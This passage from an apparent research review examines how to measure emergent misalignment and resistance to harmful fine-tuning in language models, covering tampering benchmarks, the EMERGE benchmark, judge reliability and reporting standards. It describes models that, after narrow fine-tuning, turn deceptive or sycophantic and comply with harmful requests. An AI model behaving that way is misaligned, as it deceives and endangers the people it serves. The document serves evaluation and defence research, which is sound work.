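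This is the clearest evidence that early exposure to bad behaviour can matter after narrow fine-tuning, even when the model has learned to behave well in between. Measuring how often the base models gave the misaligned answer would probably have detected the difference in pretraining. It would have helped predict the spread on the hardest task but not on the easiest.

The result may not transfer to real misalignment. The labels are arbitrary, so "misaligned" answers here involve no harm, deception or persona. The range of pretraining data is also extreme. At the top of the range, a model has never seen an aligned answer before alignment training begins. By comparison, misaligned documents made up only about 1% of the training data for Tice and colleagues' misalignment-added model. A much smaller change in pretraining might have no measurable effect.

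In the same study, Askin and colleagues also fine-tuned real language-model assistants on bad answers in three subjects and four kinds of task: giving advice, tutoring, criticising a text and summarising one. Misalignment usually spread more readily to a different subject than to a different task. A model trained on bad medical advice may therefore look much worse on questions that ask for advice than on requests for a summary, and how several models rank on misalignment could depend on how many of each the test includes.

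### Fine-tuning the base model first

A more promising metric might be how misaligned a base model becomes after a small amount of fine-tuning on narrow, flawed data. Developers could use the result to predict what the same data would do to the assistant trained from that model. This would take more compute than asking the base model questions, but far less than putting every candidate through full post-training.

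Schreiber and Goldstein's published results allow a rough check, because their 12 open models seem, judging by their names, to include three base models and their post-trained versions. The table shows the average effect of insecure code on the 10-point scale, where higher numbers mean more misalignment. The Llama base figure comes from a single run.

| Model | Effect on base model | Effect on post-trained model |
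|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, 671 billion parameters | 1.82 | 3.74 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.07 | 0.20 |

The three models rank in the same order in both columns, but with so few models this could easily be chance, and model size alone predicts the same order. The small effects in the bottom two rows could also be noise. The base models' results are poor estimates of the post-trained values, which were about twice as large in DeepSeek and less than half as large in Qwen.

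The average effect was 1.53 for Llama-3.1-70B and about zero for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. These models come from different releases, so they may not share a base model, but including them as another pair would reduce the rank correlation from 1 to 0.4.

The eleven models from the pretraining study by Tice and colleagues would allow a better test, because they are the same size and received the same post-training. Researchers could fine-tune each base model and each assistant on the three advice datasets, in 66 short training runs. They could then see whether the base model's response to narrow fine-tuning predicts its assistant's response better than the original two-choice score does.

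## How should a post-attack outcome be scored so that base models can be compared on it?

A validation study needs an outcome on which the models differ. Scores will barely vary if every assistant refuses nearly all harmful requests by default (a floor effect) or if every assistant complies after a strong attack (a ceiling effect). Even a perfect measurement of the base model would then show little or no correlation with the outcome.

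A thorough attack can easily push every model's score close to the maximum, which makes the models hard to compare. *TamperBench* tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, with 40 trials of different training settings for each model and attack. It scored replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, depending on how fully, specifically and convincingly the model complied. Every model's highest score was above 0.74, including those of five models with added defences. *TamperBench* also averaged each model's scores over the malicious attacks, which leaves more room for differences because a model may resist some attacks better than others.

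### How measurement error weakens a correlation

Near a floor or ceiling, random error can be larger than the real differences between models. The reliability of a score is the share of its variation between models that comes from real differences. If the errors in the base-model metric X and the outcome Y are unrelated, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y).

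In an invented example, a test has 200 harmful requests, and models comply with about half of them after a moderate attack. The models' true compliance rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so the true variance is 100 squared points. Chance adds a variance of p(1 − p)/200, which is 12.5 squared points when p = 0.5. The reliability of Y is then 100/112.5, or 0.89. If the true correlation is 0.8 and X has a reliability of 0.9, the observed correlation should be about 0.8 × √(0.9 × 0.89) = 0.72.

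A stronger attack raises the average rate to 98% and reduces the standard deviation of the true rates to 0.5 percentage points. The real variance is now 0.25 and the chance variance about 0.98, so reliability falls to 0.20 and the expected correlation to 0.8 × √(0.9 × 0.20) = 0.34. The metric would look weak in this study even though it is as good as before.

Asking more questions reduces this kind of error, but many studies of emergent misalignment ask few. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses 72 questions with one answer each, so one misaligned answer changes the misalignment rate by 1.4 percentage points. It treats a model as dangerous only if the rate is above 6%, which requires at least five misaligned answers if all 72 can be scored.

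A model may also answer the same question differently each time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that decisions to refuse or comply flipped between random seeds 19.4% of the time at an ordinary level of randomness and 7.8% at the lowest setting. Judging prompts by a single reply misclassified 7.6% of them, so the paper recommends at least three replies per prompt.

Both problems appear in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025), which compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B under an attack on their internal activations. On one measure of attack success, both versions scored between 92% and 99% with all three random seeds, close to the ceiling. On the other measure, the base version was more vulnerable with the first seed (66% against 42%) and less vulnerable with the third (55% against 65%). The paper describes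 this variation as not substantial, which may be fair if the aim is to show that the attack works, but the variation reversed the order of the two models.

### End rate, change or effort

Researchers can score an attack by the final harmful rate, its increase from the starting rate, or the effort needed to reach a fixed rate. These scores can give completely different results, as in this invented example of three models fine-tuned on harmful data.

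| Model | Before | After | Change | Training examples needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 1% | 95% | 94 points | 10 |
| K | 20% | 95% | 75 points | 50 |
| L | 10% | 95% | 85 points | 400 |

All three models have the same end rate. K is the most robust and J the least when they are scored by the change, but K does well only because it was the least safe model to begin with. L is the most robust by a wide margin when they are scored by the effort needed.

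The end rate describes what people would face from the attacked model, so it is the natural score for a developer with a fixed limit on risk. It is useful for comparing models only if the attack stops before the rate reaches its ceiling. After 50 examples, for instance, J would be well above 50%, K at 50% and L below it.

The change is necessary for showing that the attack did anything, but it is a risky outcome for a correlation. Let P be the rate before the attack and A the rate after it. Then

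Cov(P, A − P) = Cov(P, A) − Var(P).

If P and A are unrelated and have equal variance, subtraction alone produces a correlation of −1/√2, or about −0.71, between P and the change, A − P. A base-model metric X can show the same false relationship. If X has a correlation of 0.7 with P and none with A, its correlation with the change is 0.7 × −0.71, or about −0.5, and a researcher might conclude that safer base models suffer more damage. It is better to predict A directly and check whether X improves a prediction that already uses P.

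The attack budget avoids the ceiling because it measures the effort needed to bring each model to a target rate, such as 50%. If a model never reaches that rate, researchers can record its budget as larger than the largest one they tried, which is enough for a ranking. They should use more than one target rate, since a model might reach 50% on a small budget but 90% only on a large one.

Its main difficulty is choosing the unit. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The gap between J and L could matter to an attacker who has only a handful of harmful examples, but it might hardly matter to one who can download a dataset.

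The attack budget a model appears to withstand also depends on how hard the evaluator tried to break it. *TamperBench* cites a review which found that developers of tampering defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers find that the best defences withstand several hundred. A poorly chosen learning rate can make any model look robust, so the benchmark searches over settings for each model.

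### EMERGE and the size of a shift

Scoring emergent misalignment involves all the same choices, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful attempt so far to standardise them. Its benchmark, EMERGE, has 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours: abusive content, anti-human sentiment, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy.

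They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets that cause emergent misalignment, producing 104 fine-tuned models. For each model, they left out test items on the subject of its training data, since bad medical advice from a model trained on bad medical advice is not emergent misalignment. Each model answered every remaining prompt ten times, and two other language models judged the answers.

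They also trained a benign control for each of the 104. For 12 of the 13 datasets, the control used the same prompts with good answers instead of bad ones, so any difference between the two should come from the answers.

For behaviour b and dataset D, the score is

Δ_b(D) = [r_b(M′) − r_b(M)] / [1 − r_b(M)],

where r_b is the rate of the behaviour, M the model before narrow fine-tuning and M′ the model after it. The denominator is the headroom, meaning how far the rate could still rise. A score of 0 means no change, 1 means the worst possible rate, and a negative score means that the model improved. The paper calls M the "base model", but M is an instruction-tuned assistant, so EMERGE measures an outcome and has not tested any metric taken before post-training.

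The overall shift in the table is an average over behaviours and datasets. One of the 13 datasets trains models to make things up, and the third column shows how much each model learned to do this on subjects the dataset didn't cover.

| Model | Overall shift | Shift in the trained behaviour (hallucination) | Change in capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.995 | −6.7 points |
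| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.974 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.831 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.479 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.672 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.930 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.010 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.000 | +0.2 |

The controls averaged −0.023, against 0.233 for the models trained on bad answers. The overall shift showed no clear relation with model size, with a rank correlation of about −0.12 with the parameter count in each model's name. The models are well spread out, which a validation study needs.

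However, the two models that look most resistant had barely learned the behaviours that the hallucination and sycophancy datasets teach. This check is coarse, since only 23 hallucination questions and 71 sycophancy questions were left for it, but it gives a reason to doubt that either model is robust. Domingues and colleagues suggest that their low-rank adapters may have had less influence on Qwen3.8-27B because of its unusual architecture. Identical settings are therefore not always an equally strong attack on different models.

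Dividing by headroom makes behaviours with different starting rates easier to compare, but it only partly fixes the problem with subtraction. Δ equals 1 − [1 − r_b(M′)]/[1 − r_b(M)], so if two models end at the same rate, the one that started higher still gets the lower score. For the invented models J and K, dividing by headroom shrinks the difference from 19 points to about one, but K still ranks ahead of J.

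EMERGE's deception results show how much this matters. The questions press a model to deny something it knows or has just been told, and the assistants often did so even before narrow fine-tuning. The "after" column is approximate because it adds the average change to the starting rate.

| Model | Before | After | Change | Δ for deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 58% | 85% | 27 points | 0.641 |
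| Gemma-4-31B | 70% | 83% | 12 points | 0.425 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40% | 75% | 35 points | 0.587 |

The three scores each rank these models differently. Across all eight models, the starting rate has a rank correlation of about 0.05 with the end rate, −0.83 with the change and −0.45 with Δ. Assistants that started out more deceptive changed less only because they started closer to their end rate, and they ended up no less deceptive than the others.

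### One rate, several kinds of misalignment

Most studies report a single misalignment rate, usually from the eight questions in the original experiment by Betley and colleagues. Domingues and colleagues also put those questions to their fine-tuned models. The rate had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the overall shift across the 104 models, so it is a reasonable guide to how much a model has changed.

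The rate on the eight questions is much less informative about which behaviours changed. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on these questions, the largest difference on any one behaviour was typically 0.28, four times what resampling the test items would produce. In 68% of the pairs, at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code gave a rate of zero on the eight questions but a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Many of the identical rates are probably zeros, which would mean that the eight-question test also has a floor effect.

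Deception accounted for most of the largest differences. A base-model test of deceptive choices might therefore predict later deception but not an overall rate, or the reverse. But the behaviours overlap a great deal. After the researchers removed differences between datasets, a single underlying dimension explained 77.5% of the variation in the shifts, so eight separate correlations would not be eight independent tests of a metric.

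### The judge, the cut-off and the format

Language models do most of the scoring in this research, and the choice of judge can affect the result as much as the choice of the model being tested. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored one set of answers from a fine-tuned Llama model in several ways. The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and on whether a score exactly on the cut-off counted.

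Whether a score exactly at the cut-off counts as misaligned can change the result substantially, because judges often give round scores. For a model trained on bad legal advice, the misalignment rate was 26.87% when an alignment score of exactly 30, the usual cut-off, didn't count as misaligned and 42.00% when it did. Using the average of all possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each, gave 32.71% under either rule.

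The judge's instructions also vary. The original prompt describes the evaluator as worried that the model might be harmful, which Gupta and colleagues suspect may bias the scores. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) keeps the usual cut-offs but uses a more neutral prompt. Its rates may not be comparable with rates from the original prompt, even though both are based on counting scores below 30.

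Model rankings within one study seem to depend much less on the scoring procedure than the rates do. Both of EMERGE's judges ranked the eight models in the same order, and the rank correlation with the default order never fell below 0.976 across 15 combinations of cut-offs. Researchers can therefore compare models scored by the same procedure, but they should not build a validation set from percentages in different papers.

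However, judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. On deception, the two EMERGE judges scored only 0.44 and 0.36 for agreement with a human annotator, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These scores are based on a couple of dozen answers per behaviour. But the models' profiles also differed most on deception, so some of those differences may be judging errors.

A judge can also mistake an unusual answer format for misalignment. In *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, Hao and Andrews (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on harmless datasets. Some of the resulting models answered personal questions with database queries or structured data, and one drifted into writing fiction. The usual judge marked many of these replies as misaligned. It marked fewer when the researchers described the training data to it and told it to look for a general change in character.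 Because these instructions told the judge what to discount, it may also have excused some real misalignment.

Jan Betley, who worked on the original experiment, replied that such errors matter less for showing that emergent misalignment exists than for comparing how much of it different models have. Comparisons of base models are therefore more vulnerable to these errors. For example, a base model trained on more code might respond with code more often after fine-tuning, and its misalignment score would rise for that reason alone.

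### When the model has simply got worse

Fine-tuning can damage a model's abilities, and the damage can look like misalignment. One of Hao and Andrews' models, trained on customer-support conversations, wrongly reassured a user about a dangerous electrical stunt. The judge counted the answer as misaligned, but it may just have been a factual mistake.

The same damage can inflate scores for harmful compliance. *TamperBench* counts an attack only if the model's score on a broad knowledge test falls by no more than 10% of its original value. Relaxing the limit to 20% raised harmfulness scores, especially for two small Qwen models. With no limit, some models scored as very harmful although they had probably lost the ability to give much practical help.

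A model can also look safe because it has lost ability, since a model that writes nonsense gives few usable harmful answers. Excluding incoherent answers from the rate avoids rewarding nonsense, but leaves a smaller and possibly unrepresentative set to score. In EMERGE, the share of coherent answers fell by 26.5 percentage points for Qwen3-8B. Domingues and colleagues recalculated the shifts using only items they could score both before and after fine-tuning, and the ranking of results stayed the same.

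There was little sign that lost capability explained the study's main results. Its correlation with the shifts in hallucination, sycophancy, deception and discrimination was never stronger than −0.27. Ministral-3-14B may be an exception, because it had both the largest overall shift and the largest loss of capability.

### A minimum standard for reporting

Few developers publish anything that a validation study could use. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, gpt-oss is the only leading open-weight model whose developer has reported adversarial fine-tuning tests from before the release. Researchers will mostly have to produce the outcomes themselves, and the faults above suggest what they should report:

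- Several types of attack, scored separately. *TamperBench* found that one family of fine-tuning attacks was usually the most damaging, so a worst-case score mostly reflects that family. A metric might predict resistance to the others.
- Several budgets for each attack, given in training examples and also in time and money. At least one should leave the average model near the middle of the scale.
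- A benign control, trained with the same settings on the same prompts with harmless answers. Without one, odd data can pass for harmful data. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on nothing worse than unpopular tastes in art and music, and 5.88% of its coherent answers still counted as misaligned.
- A capability test before and after the attack, the share of incoherent answers, and a check that each model learned what the attack was meant to teach.
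- At least three training runs per model and attack, with different random seeds, and at least three replies per prompt. EMERGE used one training run for each combination, so its narrow error bars leave out variation between runs. Repeated runs would also give an estimate of reliability, which the attenuation formula needs.
- The judge, its exact instructions, the cut-offs and the treatment of borderline scores, with a sample of answers checked by people. Publishing the answers themselves would let others score them again.

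This is feasible for models that already exist. Fine-tuning each of the eleven models from Tice and colleagues on three datasets with three seeds would take 99 short training runs, and matched controls would take another 99. Snapshots saved during each run would cover the different budgets. Domingues and colleagues trained 208 adapters for EMERGE, and all but one of their models were larger than these eleven.
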